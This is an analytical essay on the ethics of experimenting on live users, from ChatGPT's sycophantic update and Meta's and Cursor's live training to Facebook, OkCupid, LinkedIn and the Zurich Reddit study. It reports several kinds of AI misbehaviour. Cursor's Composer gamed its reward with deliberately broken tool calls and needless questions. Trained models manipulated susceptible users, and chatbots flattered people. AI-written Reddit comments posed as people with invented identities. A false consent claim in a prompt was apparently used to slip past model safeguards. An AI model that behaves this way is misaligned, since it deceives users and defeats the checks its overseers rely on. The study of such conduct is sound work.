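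OpenAI's test was also weak because the company judged the update by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added as a training signal. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

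Return visits capture longer-term effects than a thumbs-up does, but they can also mislead. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends tracking whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that they come back to things that are useful. That reasoning is much more reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets than for someone who is lonely. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 recruited volunteers for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their heavy use may have been a result of their troubles rather than a cause, but either way, a company that measured success by return visits would count these people as the product's greatest successes.

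Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI found in the same research that emotional use was concentrated in a small group and might not show up in platform-wide figures. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, only 2 per cent of whom were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users are more complicated, but a company looking at the average results of such a test would see good behaviour and rising approval.

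Secrecy may also have made the fault harder to find. Users in the A/B test didn't know that other people had a different ChatGPT, and a few odd replies among a small group are easy to dismiss. Once everybody had HH, users could compare examples in public, and the fault was obvious within two days. If OpenAI had told the test group that they had a new version, some of them might have reported the flattery before the launch, though the comparison would have been slightly less reliable.

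### Training on live users at Meta and Cursor

Meta has trained a chatbot to win users' approval and tested it on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts which replies will earn a heart emoji, or "Love reaction". They used its predictions to train a moderate and an aggressive version of the Meta AI chatbot, then compared both with a baseline in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each. The aggressive version earned 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline, or about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000.

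The aggressive version also started saying goodbye for no reason. Users often give hearts to warm sign-offs, so training had rewarded them. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and a user who typed gibberish could get a new farewell each time. The extra hearts came mainly from conversations involving role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Meta could have predicted much of this. Across ten earlier models, the predicted and actual rates of hearts had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Meta's automatic scoring had also rated the aggressive version 16 per cent less helpful than the baseline and somewhat less safe. Replaying old conversations would probably have revealed the goodbyes without anyone receiving one. The live test confirmed that real people gave more hearts, but that is a weak reason to give them a version that the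 company's own scoring had rated worse.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, regularly trains its Composer model on live use. In 2026 it was giving users new checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from users' work with the current checkpoint. Software turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model to increase those rewards. Cursor then runs automated tests on the new checkpoint, releases it if they show no serious decline, and repeats the cycle.

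Cursor reports modest gains from A/B tests of Composer 1.5. Edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent.

Live training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with a broken tool call. The model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

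Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a high score, whereas a programmer who wants working code gets annoyed, which serves as a bug report. This is a fair argument for code, because a programmer can usually see that the tool has done nothing useful. It fails for flattery, because the user is pleased even though the model has misled them. The same feedback loop in a general chatbot could make sycophancy worse every five hours.

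Programmers who encountered the broken calls and needless questions probably lost little more than some time. They had also chosen Auto, the setting in which Cursor selects the model, so they had accepted some variation. But a new checkpoint every five hours would mean more than 30 a week, and no user could consider each one. A team like Model Behavior couldn't spend long examining each one by hand either. Users could agree to the practice as a whole if the company told them that their reactions train the model and that the latest checkpoint may have learned a new bad behaviour. Users who kept their own data out of training could still encounter that behaviour, because they would get a model trained on everyone else's data.

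### Testing a tool that people use for work

Professional users may care less about an odd tone than about a tool that stops behaving predictably. On 13 March 2026, the developer ramoz (2026) objected in *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* to unannounced A/B tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The complaint concerned plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan for the user to approve before it changes any files. The developer wanted Anthropic to be open about such tests and give paying customers settings to control them and a way to opt out.

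Plan mode is a sensitive place to experiment because the plan is what the user checks. Suppose one variant writes much shorter plans. A programmer might approve "update the database" without learning that the agent means to delete a table, which a longer plan would have mentioned. Approvals might rise because short plans give users less to object to, and the company could read this as an improvement. A programmer who noticed the change would still have to work out whether the fault lay in the instructions, the code or the tool, and a colleague with the other variant couldn't reproduce the problem.

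Anthropic could reasonably answer that software companies change their products all the time, and that trying a change on some customers is kinder than imposing it on all of them. Customers who pay for a coding agent also expect it to improve. But letting developers opt out would burden the company very little. If a few per cent of them insisted on a stable version, the rest would still be enough for a large test. Naming the variant on the screen would also help everyone else find the cause of a sudden change.

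The developer's complaint is only somewhat stronger because they paid. A paying user can say that the product differs from the one they bought, but a free user who loses a day's work to a bad plan has lost just as much.

### Safety routing in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some messages to a different model to protect users. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, had announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said that reasoning models take longer to answer and follow safety rules more consistently.

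Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for single messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that users otherwise got no notice, and that one user's technical review found that the system also redirected harmless emotional or personal messages.

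OpenAI therefore switched models in more situations than it had announced. Someone who read the announcement would have expected a switch in a crisis, and might have welcomed it, but would not have expected one after complaining about their boss. A promise to name the model on request is also of little use to people who don't suspect that it has changed.

Routing was both a safety measure and an experiment. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that Turley also said OpenAI wanted to "learn from real-world use before a wider rollout". There is a good safety case for routing a person in acute distress, who may be in no state to choose between models and may prefer the one that agrees with their worst thoughts. Doctors treat unconscious patients without consent on similar grounds. The argument is much weaker for an adult who is sad, or who is writing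 a violent scene for a game, because that person can still choose.

By November, at least some switched replies carried a label such as "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", according to The Decoder's account of a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Labelling was evidently possible, but it didn't satisfy the users there, who left more than 1,200 comments, with most of the replies sharply critical. Many objected to the switching itself, and some asked for paying customers to be able to turn it off. These were enthusiasts who follow the product closely, so their anger is poor evidence of what most users thought. It does show that people can feel overruled when they are told about a switch but can't refuse it.

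OpenAI did the same thing in February 2026 with its coding agent, Codex. Users learned from a thread on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, that cybersecurity checks could reroute their requests to another model. The company said it planned to add notices to all versions of Codex. Programmers need protection from that information even less than people in distress do, and OpenAI could have added the notices before it started rerouting requests.

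### Equipoise

Under a rule in medicine, researchers may randomly assign people to different treatments only when there is equipoise, which is honest uncertainty about which treatment is better. In 1987, the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed that the uncertainty should lie in the expert community as a whole, since individual doctors nearly always have a hunch. If the evidence in a trial clearly favours one treatment, equipoise ends and there is no longer a case for giving patients the other.

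On this view, OpenAI may well have had equipoise when it began testing HH. HH had done well in earlier checks, and nobody had shown that the existing version was better. Even after the Model Behavior team objected, the company's experts were divided, which is close to what Freedman meant by equipoise. But division among experts is a reason to run a better test, in this case one that measured flattery, and doesn't justify releasing HH to everyone, which removed the comparison group while the question was still open.

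Equipoise also depends on what "better" means. Meta may have been unsure which version people would enjoy more, but the baseline had already scored higher on helpfulness and safety in Meta's own scoring. Han and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that expert ratings can miss what ordinary users value. But a heart emoji doesn't show whether the advice was good, so it can't settle the dispute.

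Equipoise, or real uncertainty about which option is better, does not replace consent either. A doctor who doesn't know which of two drugs is better still has to ask the patient before assigning one at random. Companies usually run product tests without asking users because the stakes are low and because, as defenders of A/B tests point out, companies are allowed to give either version to everyone without asking. This reasoning is usually good enough when both versions are acceptable and they differ in layout, speed or length of answer.

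The case for giving some users a different version of the model is much less convincing when a company suspects a particular fault and releases the model to find out whether the suspicion is right. The company is then relying on harm to users as its evidence, whereas a test of two acceptable versions can tell it what it needs to know even if nobody is harmed. For example, if staff think that a model encourages delusions and wait to see whether delusional users get worse, they are risking those users' health to find out.

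A company often doesn't need live users to find out how much a new model flatters people. Deployment simulation can show how often the model would do so in past conversations, but not how people act after reading the flattery. A live release adds only evidence of those reactions, which are also the source of the danger. Cheng and colleagues studied them with recruited participants and designed the study to limit the risk, so even this research doesn't always require people who were never asked for consent.

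Real cases fall between the two kinds. OpenAI A/B tested HH without trying to find out whether it was sycophantic, and the test included no measure that would have detected sycophancy. In one respect that is worse than a deliberate experiment, because users bore the risk and the company didn't collect the evidence that might have justified that risk.

### A 1 per cent test on 500 million users

When OpenAI withdrew HH, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If a company with that many users tested a new version on 1 per cent of them, or 5 million people, for a week, and each person had ten conversations, the new version would handle 50 million conversations.

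If the old version gave a seriously harmful reply in 2 of every 10,000 conversations and the new one, unknown to the company, did so in 4, the test group would receive 20,000 harmful replies in the week instead of 10,000. These rates are invented, but they are in the range that studies of real traffic have found for rare faults.

Skipping the test could be far worse. If the company gave the new version to everyone and withdrew it after four days, as OpenAI did with HH, users would have about 2.9 billion conversations with it and receive about 570,000 extra harmful replies. The test would therefore prevent more harmful replies than it causes, on average, if it has more than about a 1 in 57 chance of stopping a bad launch. A test that measures only approval might have no chance of stopping one, and could even make the launch more likely, as the good results for HH did.

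The test is also much larger than it needs to be. To detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ with the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real difference), each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. With p₁ = 0.0002 and p₂ = 0.0004, n is about 118,000. About 12,000 users would have that many in a week, and they would receive about 24 extra harmful replies.

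This assumes that an AI judge recognises every harmful reply and never flags a harmless one. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless replies in both groups, the company would need about 510,000 conversations per group. The company would also need more conversations because those with the same person tend to be similar.

| Who gets the new version | Conversations with it | Extra harmful replies |
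|---|---|---|
| Just enough users, with a perfect judge | 118,000 | 24 |
| Just enough users, with a judge that raises false alarms | 510,000 | 100 |
| 1 per cent of users for a week | 50 million | 10,000 |
| All users for four days | 2.9 billion | 570,000 |

Companies run larger tests partly to measure small changes in ratings or return visits, which vary a lot between people. A company could first look for harm in a group of 50,000 and enlarge the test only if it found none. A group of that size would also be small enough to fill with volunteers.

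### Who bears the risk and who gains

Random assignment gives every user the same chance of being in the test, but some users are more likely than others to be harmed by it. A flattering reply about a business plan may do one person no harm and lead another to lose their savings. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed a potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At those rates, a test group of 5 million would include 3,500 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 7,500 with a potentially heightened attachment.

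The benefits of a test spread much more widely than its harms. If the test works, future users get a better model, including the people in the test who keep using the product. That is a fair exchange when the worst outcome for them is a clumsy answer. But a better next version is of little benefit to a woman who ends her marriage because a chatbot called her husband abusive.

The company gains in either case, because the measures it uses to choose a version also measure its commercial success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley warned staff of severe competitive pressure, and that a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI needs revenue to keep the service running, so this isn't sinister, but a team with a growth target shouldn't decide alone whether a version that brings people back is good for them. After the failure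 of HH, OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests look good, which would give a team like Model Behavior more power to stop a similar version.

Leaving distressed users and children out of risky tests seems the obvious way to protect them, because they are more likely to suffer from a bad version and less able to judge it or agree to it. The Belmont principles require the burdens of research to be shared fairly and identify groups that need extra protection.

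However, if a company tests a version only on contented adults, it does not learn how the version behaves with anyone else, and the launch becomes the first test on the people most at risk. Medical researchers made this mistake when they kept children out of most drug trials for decades, which left doctors to guess children's doses.

Excluding vulnerable users is also difficult. To exclude people in distress, a company has to assess every user's state of mind, and the complaints about routing suggest that software often mistakes ordinary emotion for a crisis. Children can give a false date of birth. Some users become vulnerable only after they join. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had signed up the year before for help with schoolwork and began discussing suicide with ChatGPT months later. A check at the start of a test would have classed him as low-risk.

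Keeping users on the old version isn't always safe, either. Anyone OpenAI had left out of the HH test would have stayed on a version that was also sycophantic.

A company could reduce these problems by changing the order of its tests. It could first run the new model on past conversations in which users seemed distressed, and have clinicians review the answers. It could then try the model on adults whose recent conversations show no sign of crisis. If any of them became distressed, it could move them to whichever model handles distress best and tell them on the screen that the model had changed. Teenagers would come last, with a parent's agreement. The company would need to agree on a measure of harm before the test began, and give someone outside the product team the authority to stop it at any stage.

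## The disputes over A/B tests at Facebook and OkCupid

Internet companies were testing variants on their users long before they had chatbots, and in the summer of 2014 two of these tests caused a public argument about consent. Facebook had changed what people saw to study their emotions. OkCupid, a dating site, had told some users that they were a good match when, by its own formula, they weren't.

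### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread through a social network, and published their results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the page where users see their friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English.

Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. It then hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Depending on the user, each post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden each time the feed loaded. For two control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

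The effect on what people wrote was tiny. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so hiding positive posts removed roughly one positive word for every five people. It also reduced the amount people wrote by about 3 per cent.

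Word counts measure mood only roughly, since software that looks for single words can count "not happy" as positive. A small average change also can't show whether a few depressed users got much worse. The privacy activist Lauren Weinstein wondered on Twitter whether the study had killed anyone, according to Fortune's *OkCupid we experiment on users too* (2014). The results don't suggest that it did, but word counts were unlikely to reveal a death. The study's paper mentions no check on users' age or mental health, and no rule for stopping early.

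The researchers argued that even tiny effects matter on a site as large as Facebook. They estimated that the smallest effect they measured would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, and emotions are linked to physical health. If effects of this size matter for public health, the argument also counts against the study, because Facebook deliberately made the feeds of about 155,000 active users less cheerful.

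The paper claimed that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because no researcher had read users' posts. Everyone accepts that policy when opening an account, which the paper described as "constituting informed consent for this research". This did not meet the Belmont Report's standard for informed consent, because nobody told users about the procedure or its purpose or let them withdraw. The journalist Kashmir Hill later reported that the policy hadn't mentioned research at the time of the experiment. Facebook added the word "research" four months afterwards.

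Kramer, who worked at Facebook, ran the experiment and analysed the data. Guillory and Hancock, who were at Cornell University, helped to design it. Cornell's review board nevertheless decided that the project fell outside its programme for protecting research participants, because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. The board may have applied its rules correctly, but this meant that academics could help plan an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people with less scrutiny than they would have faced for a small one in their own laboratory.

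In July 2014 the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) but did not retract the paper. Verma, the editor-in-chief, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on research, but he was concerned that its methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Kramer had already apologised in a Facebook post, conceding that the paper's benefits might not have justified the anxiety it caused.

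### OkCupid's false match scores

Later that month, OkCupid co-founder Rudder (2014) cheerfully described three of the site's tests in a post titled *We Experiment On Human Beings!* In one, the site removed every photo for seven hours to promote a blind-dating app. In another, it hid the text of some profiles and found that the text accounted for less than 10 per cent of what people thought of each other. Only the third test involved telling users something false.

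OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage. Pairs with high scores had longer conversations, but Rudder wondered whether this was because the formula worked or because people believed it. The company therefore told some pairs with a true score of 30 per cent that their score was 90 per cent. These users sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. It also told some good matches that they were bad ones. Pairs did best when they were a good match and knew it, but a bad match with a false high score did about as well as a good match with a false low one. OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards.

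Rudder argued that nobody knows how to build a good website without trying things out, and that anyone online is "the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time". This is a reasonable defence of testing two layouts, which doesn't involve telling users anything false. It is a poor defence of lying about match scores, because people relied on them to decide whom to approach. OkCupid could have answered its question honestly by showing some users no score at all. If good matches still had more conversations than bad ones, the formula worked to some extent even when users couldn't see its scores.

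Most of the comments under the post were friendly. One reader praised OkCupid's "honest curiosity" and said he would object only if the site started matching people who were wrong for each other. OkCupid had just admitted to doing this. Another hoped he hadn't missed out on a relationship because of the test. A third said he could no longer know whether to trust the scores, so the test had also made the scores less useful to people who had never been in it.

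### LinkedIn's experiment on 20 million users

The 2014 disputes led companies to change how they run large tests, but not to tell users about them. Facebook set up an internal panel that autumn to review sensitive research. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn varied the new contacts that its "People You May Know" feature suggested to more than 20 million users, showing some users more close contacts and others more distant ones. In 2022, researchers from LinkedIn and several universities reported in *Science* that moderately distant contacts were the most helpful to people changing jobs.

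LinkedIn's experiment was more defensible than Facebook's study. According to *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024), the project had passed an institutional ethics review. LinkedIn's privacy policy also mentioned research. The feature being tested suggests contacts, so it had to suggest somebody. Sociologists had argued since the 1970s about whether distant contacts are more useful than close ones, so nobody could say beforehand which group of users would do better.

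LinkedIn's users did not know that they were in an experiment, and jobs matter more than the slightly lower mood at issue in Facebook's. Straub and colleagues point out that such studies may have affected people's livelihoods in ways nobody will ever fully know. For example, a woman looking for work in 2017 may have missed a job, or found one, because LinkedIn mostly suggested her old colleagues as connections.

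### Michelle Meyer's defence

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer at the American health system Geisinger, thinks critics of these tests often make a mistake she calls the A/B illusion.

1. A company may give everyone version A, or give everyone version B, without asking.
2. In a random test, each person gets A or B, so the test exposes nobody to anything worse than a launch could have.
3. So the test needs no more consent than the launch.

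The argument applies only if both versions are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, give the example of Pearson, an education company that added encouraging messages to its software at some schools and not at others. People condemned the experiment, but they would probably have said nothing if Pearson had given the messages to every student, also without asking for consent. Students in the test attempted more problems without the messages, so a company that added the messages everywhere without testing them might have made the software worse for everyone.

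*Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for classroom experiments, similarly argues that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes the students to the same risk as a controlled experiment would, but learns less. Meyer also objects to leaving such decisions to intuition, arguing in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that chief executives have no special ability to predict what works. In slides for a 2019 lecture with the same title as the paper, she goes further and says that organisations with captive audiences, such as schools and businesses, often have a duty to experiment.

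LinkedIn's experiment fits this argument well. Any mix of suggestions would have helped some people more than others. If the company had chosen one mix for everyone, it would have affected just as many careers without finding out how.

### Objections to the defence

OkCupid can't justify giving a few users false scores by claiming a right to give them to everyone, because a dating site has no such right. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, a guide for health researchers, describes the risk of ordinary A/B tests as usually minimal, but favours consent or a debriefing afterwards when a test is deceptive or manipulative. OkCupid did debrief its users and correct the scores, but by then people had already spent time writing to unsuitable strangers.

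Facebook's test is harder to judge. Friends write more than anyone can read, so the News Feed always left something out, and any selection affects how people feel. Some researchers had suggested that other people's good news makes users miserable. If so, the ordinary feed might have been the harmful one. The study found that good news had the opposite effect. A defender can fairly say that it was better for Facebook to learn this in a week than to affect everyone's mood for years without knowing how.

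Critics reply that Facebook set out to change people's feelings in a way they couldn't notice. Friends who tell sad stories also affect their listeners' moods, but the listeners, unlike Facebook's users, know what they are hearing and can change the subject. This difference gives users a strong claim to know about such a test, but it doesn't show that nobody should ever run one.

The second step is also weak, because it compares the test with what the company could have done, when users have more reason to care about what it would have done. Facebook was very unlikely to launch a feed that hid up to 90 per cent of friends' cheerful posts, so without the experiment users would have kept the normal feed. The experiment therefore gave some of them a worse one. Meyer's argument is much more persuasive when the company intends to launch the new version if it does well.

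Some tests also produce knowledge that benefits only the company. One commenter on Rudder's post joked that the key to more activity on OkCupid was to overstate everyone's score. If a company learned that in private and acted on it, its users would have taken a risk only to get a worse product. Meyer could answer that companies launch features for profit all the time without asking users. That's true, but she then couldn't defend the test by saying that its evidence benefits everyone.

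Facebook and OkCupid at least published their results, and other companies may have concluded that the mistake was publishing rather than running the experiments. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments*, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn says several companies stopped working with academics on experiments after the outcry over Facebook's.

Meyer's conclusion also covers only consent. When a company launches a change to everyone, users can see it, compare experiences and complain, as they did after the flattering GPT-4o update. In a secret test, each person sees one version and doesn't know there is another. Even if a test needs no more consent than a launch, it may still call for more notice than companies usually give.

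### Whether people dislike experiments as such

Part of Meyer's view is that people object to tests of versions they would otherwise accept. Meyer and colleagues checked this in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The first study described a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of precautions against deadly infections. The average rating was 3.93 when the director put the precautions on every doctor's badge, 4.35 when they went on posters, and 2.74 when the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to compare the two.

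The same pattern appeared in most of the other situations, from retirement plans to genetic testing, and among Geisinger's own clinicians. In four of the studies, the researchers sorted participants' explanations of their ratings. Of those who read about a test, 18 per cent complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a launch made that complaint, although they had read nothing about consent either.

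This may be less irrational than it looks. A director who puts up posters everywhere seems to believe they work. If the director runs a test instead, that is an admission of not knowing what works, and patients might reasonably worry that the director cares more about the answer than about them. About a tenth of participants in the same four studies thought the experts already knew, or should have known, what worked.

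Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical condition*, ran six studies of corporate experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. When people accepted both versions being tested, they also accepted the test, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one version unacceptable, they rejected the test too, though less strongly.

The same three researchers, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, thought that Meyer and colleagues had made the wrong comparison. In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), they explain the problem with two desserts. Suppose one contains dairy, which 30 per cent of people can't eat, and the other contains peanuts, which a different 30 per cent can't eat. Then 30 per cent will object to each dessert, but 60 per cent will object to an experiment that hands out one or the other at random, even if none of them dislikes experiments.

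A fair study would therefore compare each person's rating of the test with that person's rating of the version they like less. Each participant in the 2019 studies had rated only one option, so the critics had to estimate this comparison by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven situations they re-analysed, the test scored 3.48 and the less-liked version 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They left out the hospital story and a similar one about blood pressure drugs because they thought these had another flaw. In the hospital story, a director who compares badges with posters appears to withhold one of two life-saving reminders from some patients for no stated reason.

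For *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues asked 1,955 people to rate both versions in an A/B test and the test itself.

| Situation | Rating of the less-liked version | Rating of the test | Objected to the test but to neither version | Ranked the test best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% | 37% |
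| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% | 59% |
| Consumer genetic tests | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% | 23% |
| Retirement savings | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% | 34% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% | 42% |

The test scored below the less-liked version in four of the five situations. This addresses the statistical complaint but not the one about the hospital and drug stories. The averages also don't show that most people ranked the drug test as the best option. A minority disliked it enough to pull its average rating below that of either drug.

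Researchers then disagreed about how widely the finding applies. Nina Mazar and two colleagues ran seven studies with different wording and participants from more countries. They found the aversion only in the study that copied Meyer's exactly, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that Mazar's group had changed so many details at once that nobody could tell which had mattered, and that some of its measures did show aversion. Mazar's group then discussed what it means for a finding to generalise in *Reply to Vogt et al* (2024).

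More recent evidence suggests that people's moral disapproval of experiments in surveys is a poor guide to whether they would choose one. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a scheme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39 per cent said the most moral option was to randomly test two ways of promoting the scheme. In a separate group, who knew that their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 per cent chose the test.

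Part of the gap may come from the question asked, since a person can think another option is more moral without objecting to the test. The second group were also choosing for other people, and might later earn money by predicting the results, so they had a reason to want good evidence. The study doesn't show that they would have wanted to be among the 200 households themselves.

The exchange so far clearly shows that some people object to tests of versions they would accept, but the number depends heavily on the situation and the wording. The public isn't hostile to experiments in general. Simonsohn's explanation fits the 2014 disputes better than Meyer's. He told Esade that users disliked what Facebook did to their feeds, and would have disliked it even more if Facebook had done it to everyone. The same is surely true of OkCupid's false match scores.

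People can also accept an experiment and still want to know about it. Straub and colleagues surveyed 499 American social media users, who generally found four past academic experiments acceptable. But 38.3 per cent of them called participants' awareness of a study extremely important, a larger share than for any of the eight other features listed, including the type of data.

### A test of a warmer chatbot

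These surveys didn't cover chatbots, but the arguments apply fairly directly to them. Suppose a company wants to know whether a warmer personality would make its chatbot more helpful. It keeps some users on the current version and gives others one that uses their names and responds sympathetically to their troubles.

Meyer's argument works well if only the tone changes. The man with the deposit reads that a divorce and a dispute with a landlord must be exhausting, and then gets the same account of tenancy law as before. The company could give everyone this version tomorrow. Some people would like it and others would find it cloying, and a test might show that the extra sympathy makes the advice harder to find.

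A change of tone can also change the advice. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford reported in 2025 that training language models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users sounded sad. A company that knows this can't assume that making its model friendlier is harmless. If the new version tells the man that he is obviously right and his landlord is a crook, he gets worse advice, and the company had reason to expect it. Meyer's first step then fails, because the company shouldn't knowingly give that version to everybody.

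Some warm messages would also be false in the same way as OkCupid's scores. If the chatbot tells the man that it has been worrying about him since yesterday, he may believe it and feel obliged to reply. The company should remove such lines before the test, since it shouldn't launch them anyway.

Simonsohn advises companies that are unsure whether users would accept a version to survey them first. This is cheap and sensible, but people can judge only what the survey describes. Users would probably have accepted the GPT-4o update of April 2025 if they had been asked about a friendlier ChatGPT. It would be better to tell them that the friendlier version might agree with people more often when they are wrong, and how much more often. The company could estimate the increase beforehand by replaying old conversations with the new version.

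If the replay showed no loss of accuracy, the company could test the warmer version without asking each user, on the same grounds that would let it launch that version. It should still tell people about the test, as Simonsohn also recommends, even if that makes the result slightly less reliable. The man would then know that the company was testing the new sympathy, and could take it less personally.

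## Field experiments on people who were never asked

Facebook, OkCupid and LinkedIn experimented on people who had at least signed up to their sites. University researchers have experimented on strangers who had no dealings with them and didn't know a study was under way. Three of these experiments caused disputes that are relevant to what AI companies do. One took place on an internet forum, one among programmers and one inside people's web browsers.

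### AI-written comments on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there through accounts that appeared to belong to people.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's abstract, describes three kinds of reply. Models wrote the first kind from the post alone. For the second, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could be tailored to them. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, software produced 16 drafts, an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for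 harmful content.

The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that nobody had since deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and the third kind 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human replies. The gap between personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, brought no measurable gain. Dropping more than half of the posts could have inflated the rates if people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete theirs. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* points out that Reddit already hosts so much AI-generated content that some of the posters the team tried to persuade may themselves have been AI models.

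Many of the comments included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found that 42.9 per cent made a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma. A model labelled the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors in the 100 cases they checked.

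The team had submitted the plan to a faculty ethics committee at Zurich in April 2024, as one of four studies. The committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding. The team told nobody on the forum beforehand and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI content.

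In a public post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's volunteer moderators objected that the team had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The profiling prompt also contained the false statement that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Pursuit concludes that the team wrote this to get around the models' safety restrictions. If so, the team knew that consent was the normal condition for such profiling.

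The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise and to advise against publication. They told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April. By then the university had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised.

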